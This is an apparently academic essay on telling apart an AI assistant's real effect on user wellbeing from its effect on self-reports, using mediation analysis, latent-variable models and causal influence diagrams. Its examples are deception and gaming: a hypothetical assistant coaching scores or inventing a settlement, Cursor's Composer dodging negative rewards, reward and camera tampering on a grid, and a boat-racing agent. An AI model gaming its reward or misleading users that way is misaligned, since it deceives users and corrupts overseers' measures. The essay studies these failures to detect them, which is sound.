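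Random tips are a kind of sham, and so is the conversation about hobbies in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which left out only the personal advice. A developer could go further by comparing two versions of an assistant without telling users which one they have, or that the versions differ in any particular way. Both groups would then have fairly similar expectations.

Researchers can also do the opposite and hold the system fixed while varying what they say about it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to the same mental health chatbot after hearing that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who thought it was caring rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

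Some of these effects go beyond ratings. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023), Kosch and colleagues told people that an adaptive AI was helping them with word puzzles when there was no AI. Participants expected to do better with the AI, and after finishing they still thought they had. In a study by Kloft and colleagues (2024), participants tended to do slightly better at telling letters apart when they believed an AI was adjusting the screen, even if the researchers had said it would make them worse. A statistical model of their decisions suggested that they were gathering more information before answering. If so, the belief changed how people worked, and the effect is more like *e* than *b*.

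A developer could combine the two methods by randomly varying both the assistant and its description. Some users of each version would be told that it is the new one, and others that it is the old one. Comparing the descriptions estimates *e* + *b*, and comparing the assistants estimates *t*. Users would have to agree in advance that they might be misled.

But even perfect blinding wouldn't reveal the coaching in the landlord example. Suppose one version of the assistant tells users that most people in their position answer 8, and the other doesn't. No user knows which version they have, and all expect the same amount of help. The coached users still report 1.5 points more, because the coaching is in the conversation and doesn't depend on which arm they think they are in. The trial would count all 1.5 points as *t*, the effect of the active part.

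A pill can affect a patient's answer through the body or through what the patient believes about the pill, and a good placebo controls for the belief. Unlike a pill, a chatbot works through words, and some of those words can be about the rating. Blinding controls for users' expectations of the chatbot, but not for what it says to them about the rating.

Assessors who don't know which version of the assistant a user had would help only if they measured something the assistant couldn't change just by persuading the user. An assessor who phones to ask about life satisfaction will hear the coached answer, but one who visits the flat can see whether the landlord has made the repairs. For medical trials in which patients know their treatment, *Navigating blinding challenges in complex intervention trials* recommends pairing the patient's own report with a blinded measure, and being more cautious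 if the two disagree.

In the asthma trial, the blinded measure came from a machine that measured airflow, and its disagreement with the patients' reports was obvious. There is no equivalent machine for wellbeing. A visit to the flat would reveal the false settlement, but it would show no benefit from the corrected fear, since that user's flat was never going to change. Sleep records might show the benefit of the correction, but they might equally show the benefit of the lie for as long as the user believed it.

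## Can data tell an effect on the report from an effect on wellbeing?

A developer who runs a trial of an assistant gets one number for each action, the average rise in reports. In the landlord example, that number is 1.0 for settling the dispute and 1.5 for coaching, but the developer can't tell from these numbers which path the rise came by. Statisticians use *causal mediation analysis* to divide an effect between paths when a cause works partly through a variable in between, called a *mediator*, which here is wellbeing.

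In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the quantities most people now use. One of his examples is a birth-control pill that researchers suspect of causing blood clots. The pill may raise the risk of clots directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which can itself cause clots.

For the assistant, let *W(a)* be the user's wellbeing after action *a*, and let *R(a, v)* be the report the user would give after action *a* if their wellbeing had the value *v*. Write 0 for doing nothing. Then:

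- total effect = *R(a, W(a))* − *R(0, W(0))*
- natural direct effect = *R(a, W(0))* − *R(0, W(0))*
- natural indirect effect = *R(0, W(a))* − *R(0, W(0))*

The total effect is the difference between the user's report when the assistant acts and their report when it does nothing. The natural direct effect is the change in the report if the assistant acts but the user's wellbeing stays where it would have been without the action, so the report can change only through the reporting process. The natural indirect effect is the change in the report if the assistant does nothing but the user's wellbeing changes as if it had acted. Researchers then average each effect over many users.

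If an assistant settles the dispute and also coaches the user, the direct effect is 1.5 and the indirect effect is 1.0, for a total of 2.5.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that the indirect effect includes every path through the mediator. The false settlement therefore has an indirect effect of 1.2 if comforting false beliefs count as wellbeing, but mediation analysis cannot determine whether they do.

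### When the paths interact

The sum works only if coaching adds the same amount whether or not the dispute is settled. That may well be false, because a coached user is already near the top of the scale and has less room to go up. Suppose the numbers look like this instead:

| Points added to the report | Wellbeing as it was | Wellbeing after a settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Not coached | 0 | 1.0 |
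| Coached | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The direct effect is still 1.5 and the indirect effect is still 1.0, but the total is only 2.1. Pearl proved a relation that holds in every case:

total effect of acting = indirect effect of acting − direct effect of undoing the action

Undoing the action directly means keeping wellbeing at its improved level and removing only the coaching. This lowers the report from 2.1 to 1.0, a change of −1.1. Subtracting that change from the indirect effect of 1.0 gives the total effect, 1.0 − (−1.1) = 2.1. In linear models, undoing an action has exactly the opposite effect to doing it, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

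Pearl's aspirin example shows that a total effect can differ from the sum of the direct and indirect effects. A drug gives a patient headaches, so they take aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect, because without it the patient would have taken no aspirin. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is also zero, yet taking the drug leads to recovery.

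When coaching and the settlement interact, the developer also has to choose how much of the total effect to attribute to wellbeing. The settlement raises the reported score by 1.0 for an uncoached user and by 0.6 for a coached one. Rewarding the uncoached figure seems better, because otherwise coaching would change the apparent value of real help.

### What the method assumes

To calculate the direct effect, the developer needs *R(a, W(0))*, the report of a user who has been coached and helped but whose wellbeing is what it would have been without either. Nobody gives that report. Pearl credits James Robins and Sander Greenland with pointing out that measuring it would mean testing the same people twice, with and without the treatment. Researchers therefore estimate it by comparing different people, which takes several assumptions:

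- Every kind of user has some chance of receiving each action, and users with the same level of wellbeing turn up under each.
- Nothing unrecorded influences both which action a user gets and their wellbeing or report. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Nothing unrecorded influences both wellbeing and the report. Random assignment of the action doesn't take care of this, because nobody assigns wellbeing at random.
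- The action doesn't change some further variable that affects both wellbeing and the report. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) includes this among the conditions for estimating natural effects.
- The report a user would give after the action, at any given level of wellbeing, is unrelated to the wellbeing the same user would have had without the action.

The last of these is the *cross-world* assumption, which *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) also relies on. This assumption could easily be wrong for the assistant. Agreeable people may be more content without coaching and also more responsive to hints about what to answer. A developer who has measured agreeableness can adjust for it, but no experiment can confirm that the adjustment was enough, because nobody can be both coached and not coached in the same month.

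If the assumptions hold, Pearl's formulas give both effects from ordinary data. In the simplest case they are:

direct = Σᵥ [ average report(*a*, *v*) − average report(0, *v*) ] × share with wellbeing *v* under 0

indirect = Σᵥ average report(0, *v*) × [ share with *v* under *a* − share with *v* under 0 ]

For the direct effect, the developer compares the reports of coached and uncoached users who have the same wellbeing, then averages the differences. For the indirect effect, the developer takes the reports of uncoached users and calculates how their average would change if wellbeing were distributed as it is after the action. Both calculations need *v*, each user's actual wellbeing, which the developer can't observe and so asks users to report.

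### Two worlds with the same reports

Without *v*, suppose a randomised trial finds that an action raises reports by 1.0 on average. In one possible world the action raised wellbeing by 1.0 and left the reporting process alone. In another it did nothing for wellbeing, and users now answer 1.0 higher. The action could even have lowered wellbeing by 0.5 and added 1.5 through coaching. If the report is wellbeing plus an error, then:

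effect on the report = effect on wellbeing + effect on the error

That is one equation with two unknowns. As with placebo effects, neither a larger sample nor random assignment helps to divide the sum.

Epidemiologists call this *differential measurement error*, meaning that the error depends on which treatment a person received. Miguel Hernán and Stephen Cole showed in 2009 how to draw it in a causal graph, with an arrow from the treatment to the error in measuring the outcome. *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?* uses a similar graph for survey methods, in which answering by phone or online can affect the gap between a person's true value and their recorded answer.

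Instruments that don't rely on anyone's opinion can also have this problem. *Accelerometer measurement error in a randomized physical activity intervention trial* examines motion sensors that recorded how active breast cancer survivors were. The error was nondifferential, meaning the same in both arms, but it still made the exercise programme look less effective than it was. According to the article, differential error typically arises when the treatment changes something else that is related to the instrument's error. For the assistant, that other factor could be the user's idea of a normal score.

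Sometimes researchers can at least recover the direction of an effect. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* summarises VanderWeele and Hernán's result that if two measured variables are positively associated, their errors are uncorrelated, and a further condition on the shape of the effect holds, then the true effect is positive. When the errors are positively correlated, a negative association is even stronger evidence of a negative effect, since the errors alone would tend to produce a positive association.

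By the same reasoning, if the assistant's influence on the reporting process can only raise answers, wellbeing cannot have risen more than reports did, and a fall of 0.5 in reports means that wellbeing fell by at least 0.5. But this influence may also lower answers, as it would have in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues if the sycophantic AI raised people's standards for their friends.

### Adding a second measure

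To divide the rise between wellbeing and the reporting process, the developer needs more information, most obviously another measure of wellbeing. Suppose earlier research shows that sleep quality recorded by a watch differs by 0.5 for every 1-point difference in wellbeing. An assistant that settles the dispute and coaches the user raises the report by 2.5 and sleep quality by 0.5. From the change in sleep, the developer would infer that wellbeing rose by 1.0 and attribute the remaining 1.5 to the reporting process.

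This calculation assumes that the assistant can affect the watch's readings only by improving the user's life, and that a settlement helps sleep as much as other improvements of the same size do. But if someone has been lying awake over a deposit, a settlement might improve their sleep more than their wellbeing.

Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, set out the general method. A *latent outcome* is something researchers can't observe directly, such as prejudice or wellbeing. Each measure *j* of person *i* equals the latent outcome η times a factor λ, plus an error:

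*Y*ᵢⱼ = λⱼ × ηᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Researchers set λ to 1 for one measure to fix the unit, and can estimate λ for the others from how the measures vary together. They then divide each measure by its λ and average the results, giving noisier measures less weight. More measures make the estimate more precise, though each one adds less than the last.

Averaging reduces random errors, but it can't remove an error that the treatment adds to all the measures. Fu and Green therefore assume that the treatment doesn't affect the errors. *Causal Inference for Latent Outcomes Learned with Factor Models* (2025) makes the equivalent assumption that a treatment affects the observed data only through the latent outcome. For the assistant, this means assuming there is no coaching.

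The assumption has consequences that a developer can check. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) proved in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* that if a treatment affects the answers only through one latent variable, dividing its effect on each question by that question's λ must give the same number for every question. The table applies this to a question about life satisfaction (λ = 1) and one about sleep (λ = 0.5).

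| What happened | Effect on life satisfaction | Effect on reported sleep | Effects divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing rose by 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| The assistant coached the life-satisfaction answer | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 and 0 |
| The assistant taught the user to answer everything generously | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

The test detects coaching aimed at one question, but not a general habit of answering generously, because that habit raises both answers in the same proportion as a real improvement would.

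It can also raise a false alarm. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tried it on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, the five-item questionnaire that Anderson and colleagues suggest for evaluating AI systems. Their theorem applies to any variable, so they used deaths among about 12,000 people in an American study of health and ageing. An earlier analysis of that study found that people in the top third of scores were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as people in the bottom third. When the items were analysed separately, four gave similar figures, from 0.72 to 0.85. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", gave 0.98, which means almost no relationship.

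If one latent variable explained all five items, the test statistic would average about 4, but it was 57, even though nobody had coached the respondents. The scale seems to cover several things that affect health in different ways, and VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still consider it useful. Similarly, a real settlement would probably raise scores on "The conditions of my life are excellent" more than on the item about regret, so a developer who treated every failed test as a sign of coaching would sometimes penalize an assistant for helping.

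Fu and Green's own example shows the method working under better conditions. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had canvassers talk to people at their doors about immigrants, either in a full conversation that included exchanging personal stories or in a shorter one that didn't. They then measured attitudes to undocumented immigrants with five questions and views on immigration policy with three. In Fu and Green's analysis of 1,578 people, the full conversation raised the attitude measure by 0.418 and the policy measure by 0.689, a ratio of 1.65. The ratio for differences between people before the canvassing was 1.55. The conversation therefore changed the two measures in nearly the same proportion as they already differed between people.

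They also tested whether the questions worked the same way in all the groups. The evidence of a difference was weak (p = 0.171), but they don't rule one out.

Kalla and Broockman took care to keep participants from connecting the surveys with the canvasser's visit. An AI developer could copy this by having someone else ask about life satisfaction in a survey with no visible link to the assistant. That should reduce any wish to please the assistant, though it wouldn't undo the coaching.

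### Asking about something the action could not change

The developer can also ask a question whose true answer coaching can't have changed. For example, it might describe a fictional tenant and have every user rate the tenant's life from 0 to 10. If coached users rate the tenant's life 1.5 points higher than other users do, they must be using the scale differently, and the developer can subtract 1.5 from their ratings of their own lives. Epidemiologists call an outcome like this a *negative control*.

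The subtraction assumes that the assistant shifts users' ratings of themselves and of the fictional tenant equally. But an assistant that says "most people in your position answer 8" may affect only what users say about themselves. In that case, their ratings of the tenant don't change, so the subtraction doesn't remove the assistant's effect on the report.

Gallup's poll shows how wrong such a correction can be. The question about worry the day before was a kind of negative control, and the political questions barely affected answers to it. A researcher who used those answers to correct the ladder scores would have concluded that the scores needed almost no correction.

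### Randomising the help and the coaching separately

A developer who knows what the coaching consists of can assign it at random, separately from the help. This takes four groups of users:

| Average rise in reports | No coaching | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| No settlement | 0 | 1.5 |
| Settlement | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The difference across either row is the effect of coaching, 1.5, and the difference down either column is the effect of settling, 1.0. If the assistant had always done both, the developer would have seen only the combined effect of 2.5. With all four cells, the developer can divide that total into its two parts and check whether they interact. If the last cell were 2.1 instead of 2.5, for example, settling would add 1.0 without coaching but only 0.6 with it.

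This replaces a question about what one user would have done in two worlds with a question about what different groups actually do. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation on this basis. Because the theory avoids cross-world comparisons, researchers can test its claims in future randomised trials.

The four groups are probably the best evidence a developer can get about a known form of coaching, but they rely on the assumptions that the coaching doesn't affect wellbeing and that the settlement doesn't affect the reporting process. The second assumption worries me more. A user who has just got their deposit back may add 0.3 points to thank the assistant. The settlement would then have improved wellbeing by 0.7 points, but the table would be the same.

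The developer also has to be able to switch the coaching on and off. This is easy when the coaching is a sentence about what other people answer, because a filter could delete it for a random half of users. It is much harder when the coaching is a remark about the user's closest friends just before the question, because the same remark could be ordinary kindness. A system in training may also find ways to raise the rating that the developer hasn't thought of and so can't randomly assign.

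### Path effects that no experiment can identify

The obstacle so far has been that nobody can observe wellbeing. Even with a perfect wellbeing meter, we still could not identify some path effects from data.

Pearl had left open which path effects researchers can estimate. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the rule for an effect that includes some paths and excludes others. If a variable lies on an included path and also has an excluded path to the outcome, no combination of experiments on the variables in the graph can determine the effect. If there is no such variable, and there are no hidden common causes, experiments can determine it.

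They call the variable a *recanting witness*, because it has to behave along one path as if the action had happened and along another as if it hadn't. In their medical example, the drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and by prompting doctors to prescribe antibiotics. Researchers can't isolate the part of the drug's effect that would remain if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without the drug.

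Coaching can easily create a recanting witness. If the assistant says that most people in the user's position answer 8, the user may change their belief about how they compare with others. That belief can affect their wellbeing, because some people feel worse when they think others are doing better. It can also affect what they take an 8 to mean. The developer wants to count the belief's effect on wellbeing but not its effect on how the user interprets the scale.

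Avin and colleagues prove that the problem exists with two imaginary worlds, whose numbers fit this case. In both worlds, two thirds of users believe they are doing as well as other people if they don't see the remark, and one third believe it if they do. In the first world, the remark changes everyone's mind, so the believers start to doubt and the doubters are reassured. In the second, it makes a third of users stop believing and doesn't change what the rest think.

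In both worlds, any experiment gives two thirds without the remark and one third with it. But the path effect depends on how the two beliefs are paired within a person, because it combines a user's wellbeing after hearing the remark with the same user's scale use had they not heard it. When Avin and colleagues add an outcome to their two worlds, the quantity they need is 1 in the first and 5/6 in the second.

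*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the developer's graph. It considers a cause that can affect an outcome by four paths, through two variables in sequence. Data can determine the effects of two of the paths under standard assumptions. The other two both begin with the first variable, and separating them requires stronger assumptions. If the first variable is the belief and the second is wellbeing, these two paths run from the belief to scale use and from the belief to wellbeing.

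In linear models, however, researchers can identify path effects even with a recanting witness. The landlord example mostly assumes that effects add up this way. For real users, a developer would have to defend that assumption rather than infer it from the data.

### What do causal reward models separate?

Since 2025 several teams have applied causal graphs to *reward models*, which predict how people would judge an answer and supply the reward in chatbot training. These models often learn to reward superficial features. For example, if the answers people preferred happened to be longer, a reward model may give longer answers higher scores.

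In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) divided an answer's features into causal ones, such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. They had a language model rewrite answers to make one causal feature better or worse, and trained the reward model to prefer the better version. They also attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labelled each pair a tie, so that the reward model would learn not to reward differences in style. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose by up to 5.4%.

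*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's internal summary of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from one. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the split to make those predictions fail. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how well one can reconstruct the user's question from the answer. This score favoured an original answer over a restyled version with the same facts 87.7% of the time. It was near chance at telling the answers people preferred from those they rejected, so the paper uses it only as an addition to human preferences.

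These methods could reduce flattery, and the one based on reconstructing the question might penalise an assistant that brings up satisfaction scores in a conversation about a deposit. But they sort the features of an answer, while coaching changes the person who rates it. Yang and colleagues treat a feature as causal if it helps predict people's judgments, and coaching meets that standard because it makes users give higher ratings. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the link between an answer's causal features and its true reward would stay the same with a different labeller. An assistant that shifts a user's standards over a month has, in effect, chosen a different labeller.

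Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, come closest to including the rater. They model each answer as a treatment and the rater's choice as its outcome, and they add a variable for the rater's characteristics. Medical experts, for instance, may ask harder questions and also prefer more technical answers, which can make a reward model less accurate about what other people want. But they assume that each person has fixed preferences over all possible answers, and their graph has no arrow from the answers back to the rater. Adding one would require data on the same people over time, while most preference datasets record only which of two answers somebody chose.

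## When does a system have an incentive to tamper with the report?

The wellbeing graph has an arrow from the assistant's action to the reporting process. To work out whether training would reward the assistant for influencing that process, researchers can use a *causal influence diagram*, which adds a decision and a goal to an ordinary causal graph. People first used influence diagrams to improve their own decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do when developers train it to maximise an objective. Others have since used such models to study deception and manipulation, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026).

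The wellbeing graph becomes a causal influence diagram once each variable has a type:

- **Decision node (drawn as a square):** the assistant's action
- **Chance nodes (circles):** living conditions, beliefs, wellbeing, the reporting process and the report
- **Utility node (a diamond):** the reward, with an arrow from the report

Dotted arrows into the decision, called *information links*, show what the system can observe before it acts. The assistant can read the user's messages and last month's report, so both have links to the action. Wellbeing has no link because the assistant never observes it directly.

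A *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose an action based on what it observes. An optimal policy earns the highest expected reward. A month of conversation contains many actions, but we can treat the choice of a policy as a single decision. The drawback is that the diagram no longer shows which action an incentive belongs to, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group.

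### The test for an incentive

A system may benefit from a change it can't make. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a chess program, which would always gain if its opponent resigned at once but usually can't cause this. They wanted a definition of an incentive that covers only what a system can influence and would gain or lose by influencing.

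The resulting *instrumental control incentive* is easiest to understand by imagining that the system makes its decision twice. One copy of the decision affects the world only through a variable *X*, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first choice makes a difference to the expected reward, the system has an instrumental control incentive on *X*. In symbols, there must be some alternative action *d* for which

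E[ *U*(*X* as it would be after *d*) ] ≠ E[ *U* ]

Here *U* is the reward under an optimal policy, E is the expected value given what the system has observed, and everything except *X* and its consequences stays as the optimal policy would make it. The inequality must hold for every optimal policy. The difference between the two sides is a natural indirect effect on the reward, a quantity that mediation analysis tries to estimate.

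In the landlord example, the optimal action is coaching, which earns 1.5 points. If the reporting process were instead as it would be after doing nothing, the reward would fall to 0. If the user's beliefs were as they would be after the false settlement, it would rise to 2.7, and if living conditions were as they would be after a real settlement, it would rise to 2.1. The assistant has an incentive to control all three variables because changing any one of them in this way would change the reward. The developer wanted only the incentive on living conditions, but the definition doesn't treat it as better than the others.

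One can often check for an incentive without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to the reward. Otherwise, either the system can't affect *X* or changing *X* can't change the reward.

A path in the diagram doesn't prove that there is an incentive, because the effect along it may be zero. The diagram is the same for a user who always answers 10, for example, even though coaching them wouldn't change their answer. The diagram also can't show how strong an incentive is, so a remark that adds 1.5 points looks the same as one that adds 0.01.

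Finding no path is reassuring only if the developer has drawn the right arrows. If the developer leaves out the arrow from the action to the reporting process, the test will show no incentive to coach. Gallup's political questions changed people's answers without changing their lives, which is a good reason to include that arrow.

An incentive also differs from a reason for acting. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that a system intends an outcome if, roughly, another action would have been just as good for it had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Intention in this sense passes the same path test, and we can look for it in behaviour by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the system changes what it does. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told them to call for help and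 not treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, so by this test it had intended to get the user an ambulance.

To test whether the assistant mentions other people's answers in order to influence the user's score, a developer could tell it that the user has already submitted this month's score and see whether it stops. But this test can mislead. For example, GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the request look dangerous, but a naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had wanted the user to learn how to make the explosive.

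### Two kinds of tampering

A reward depends on a reward function and on the information that the function receives, and a system might interfere with either. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues call interfering with the function *reward function tampering*. A system does this when it influences the function by breaking the conditions under which the developer expected the function to be right. The system might edit the function's code, or it might influence the human data that developers use to train the function, which is *feedback tampering*.

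*Input tampering* leaves the function alone but makes the information it receives misleading. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS wrongly show it at the destination, and stop driving. Some changes to the input are harmless, such as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows something else, so the designer has to decide how much to allow.

Coaching can be either kind of tampering, depending on what the developer does with the reports.

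| Use of the reports | What coaching changes | Kind of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Each report is the reward | The number that a fixed rule receives | Input tampering |
| Reports train a reward model, which then scores the assistant | The data from which the reward model learns | Feedback tampering |

In the first design, coaching a user raises the reward from that user. In the second, the effect can spread to conversations with other users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes Meta's reward model for Love reactions, which was trained on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. A reward model trained this way on coached satisfaction scores could learn to associate remarks about other people's answers with high scores. It would then reward those remarks in every conversation, even with users who ignore them.

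Whether the false settlement is also tampering depends, as with deceptive inflation, on whether relief based on a falsehood counts as wellbeing.

A system can also affect which responses count. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, using rewards based on users' responses. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer had made an invalid request to another program, so Composer learned to avoid bad rewards by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

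Wellbeing surveys have a similar weakness. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people whose depression did not improve stopped filling in the questionnaire sooner than people who got better. An assistant could therefore raise its average score by driving unhappy users away before the end-of-month survey. The developer could count a missing answer as a low one, but that would also penalise the assistant when contented users were too busy to answer.

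Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds of tampering with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designer wants it to earn a point for each diamond in a goal area and lose one for each rock. In the first version, one tile sets the points for rocks and another sets the points for diamonds, and the agent can switch each setting between 1 and −1 by stepping on the tile. At the start the settings wrongly reward rocks, and visiting the user corrects them. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both to 1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. In the second version, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera. It earns the most by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

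### Judging the future by today's reward function

One remedy for feedback tampering is *current-reward-function optimisation*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite their own code. Normally, a system that plans ahead adds up the rewards it expects to receive, each from whatever reward function is in force at the time. With this remedy, it scores every future state with the reward function it has now:

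- ordinary objective: the sum of *R*(state at time *t*; reward function at time *t*)
- current-reward-function objective: the sum of *R*(state at time *t*; reward function now)

Suppose a developer retrains an assistant's reward model every week, and the model scores the user's life from records rather than from the latest report. Over three weeks, settling the dispute is worth 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 points under either objective. Coaching doesn't change the user's life, but it causes later reward models to score the same life 1.5 points higher. Coaching is therefore worth 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 points under the ordinary objective and nothing under the other.

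The remedy has two versions. In one, the system takes into account that a future reward function will guide its future actions, which gives it a reason to preserve the current one. On the grid, this system avoids the user who would correct it and gathers rocks. In the other, the system plans as if it would keep following the current reward function. It has no reason to prevent the correction or to change the settings itself, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

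The second version requires the reward function to be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through what the system does. It must also be *state-based*, meaning that the score for a future state doesn't depend on which reward function is in force by then. The first version also requires that reward functions contain no information about how the world will change.

A reward model on a company's servers may be close to private, but the standards a user applies to their own life are not, because they also affect what the user does. If each report is itself the reward, this remedy does nothing to prevent coaching, because the reward function never changes and today's function would still score a coached 8 above an honest 6.5.

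The remedy also preserves any flaws in the current reward function. Meta trained its chatbot against a reward model learned from earlier conversations, so the chatbot couldn't increase its reward by changing that model. It still learned to say "Sending Love!" because the model already gave such goodbyes high scores. Carroll and colleagues describe a related problem, *reward lock-in*, in which a system trained on a person's initial preferences benefits from keeping them unchanged.

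Everitt and colleagues also discuss direct learning and counterfactual reward functions, which let a system plan for corrections to its reward function without resisting them.

### Rewarding the system's belief instead of the report

Input tampering needs a different remedy. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) considers the *delusion box*, an imaginary device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. An agent whose reward depends on its observations will use the box to see whatever gives it the most reward. Hibbard proposes that the agent instead build a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculate its reward from that model.

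Hibbard uses his own dogs as an example. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs, not his view of them, so he doesn't want to be deceived about how they are. An agent rewarded in this way would gain nothing from a picture of a diamond that it knew was a picture.

Hibbard supports the proposal with two simple examples and doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents. He also accepts that a designer has to specify what the agent should look for in its model, such as people and their health or happiness, before the agent has learned that model. The agent may never find anything that matches.

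Everitt and colleagues also require the reward function to interpret the system's beliefs correctly, because otherwise the system could gain by entering a state that the function misinterprets. Observations must also sometimes show whether the task is getting done. This condition holds on the grid because the agent starts with a clear view and can clear its camera again.

For wellbeing, that last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose coaching leads a user to answer 8 instead of 6.5. An assistant whose model includes the effect of coaching on answers will expect an 8 even if the user's life hasn't changed, so it won't treat the answer as evidence of improvement. But a model in which the coaching really cheers people up also predicts an 8. If the assistant learns only from reports, it has no basis for preferring the first model to the second.

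The remedy has a better chance with the false settlement, because letters and repairs leave evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone feels. The assistant has the correspondence with the landlord, so its model can represent that no settlement exists even while the user sincerely believes in one. Rewarding the assistant's belief could then deny it credit for the repairs, which rewarding the user's report could not do.

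Conversations might provide similar evidence about feelings. Tieleman and colleagues trained a model to estimate depression from a user's first week of conversation with Ash, an AI mental health tool, without seeing the user's answers to a depression questionnaire. On 422 users it hadn't been trained on, its estimates correlated at 0.67 with the questionnaire scores and were off by about 4 points on average on a 0–27 scale. Another model checked for conflicts between what people said and their questionnaire answers, and found direct evidence against the overall score in 10.1% of conversations. Among people with the lowest depression scores, the figure was 33.3%.

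So conversations can contain information that contradicts a report. But the researchers trained their model to predict the questionnaire score and treated the contradictions as errors in the training data. A model trained this way learns what people who talk in a certain way tend to answer, including the effects of any habits they have when answering.

The users had filled in the questionnaire before their first conversation, so Ash could not have coached those answers. If a developer later retrained the model on coached users' answers, the model would learn to give higher wellbeing estimates for the same words. Even if the model were trained only on the original answers, an assistant rewarded by its estimates would have an incentive to influence what users say in conversation. Conversations would provide richer evidence than a single number, but the assistant could still distort it, for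 example by steering users away from talking about their sleep.

### When reports can be wrong in any way

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that a system, however clever, cannot work out which reports to trust without some assumption about how reports go wrong. In their model, each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1. A *corruption function* turns the true reward into the one the system observes, and it can do this differently in each state.

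Take two actions from the landlord example, with reports and wellbeing rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and new invented numbers:

| Action | Report | Wellbeing in world 1 | Wellbeing in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the dispute | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Coach the user | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

World 2 is absurd because a remark about scores transforms the user's life there, while having working heating hardly helps. But both worlds produce the same reports, so a system that learns only from reports can't tell them apart and has to behave the same way in both.

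*Regret* is the amount by which a system falls short of the best it could have done. A system that always settles has no regret in world 1 and a regret of 0.8 in world 2, and one that always coaches has the reverse. Tossing a coin to choose between settling and coaching gives an expected regret of 0.4 in both worlds, which is the lowest worst case of any rule.

The general proof works the same way. For every possible world there is a mirror world, in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. Whatever a system does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no system's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst system.

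A second theorem covers systems that treat the observed reward only as evidence of the true one. A system rewarded for its beliefs about wellbeing would also have to use reports this way. Everitt and colleagues make the problem much easier by assuming that the system can reach any state and stay there, that high rewards are common, and that only a few states are corrupt. The system can still fail almost completely. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average regret in the worst case is 0.99 per step, even if only two of them are corrupt. The system accounts for some observed rewards being false but has no way of finding out which.

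These are worst cases, and a developer can reasonably rule out world 2, but they would do so from general knowledge about heating and money rather than from the reports.

A developer might also assume that no assistant can distort a report by more than some fixed amount. If coaching can raise a report by at most 1.5 points and can never lower it, choosing the action with the highest report loses at most 1.5 points of wellbeing. Everitt and colleagues reject this kind of assumption because it fails in all their examples. One is a boat-racing program that scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. The assumption is more plausible for a single remark to a user than for a month of conversation with a system rewarded for finding whatever raises the score.

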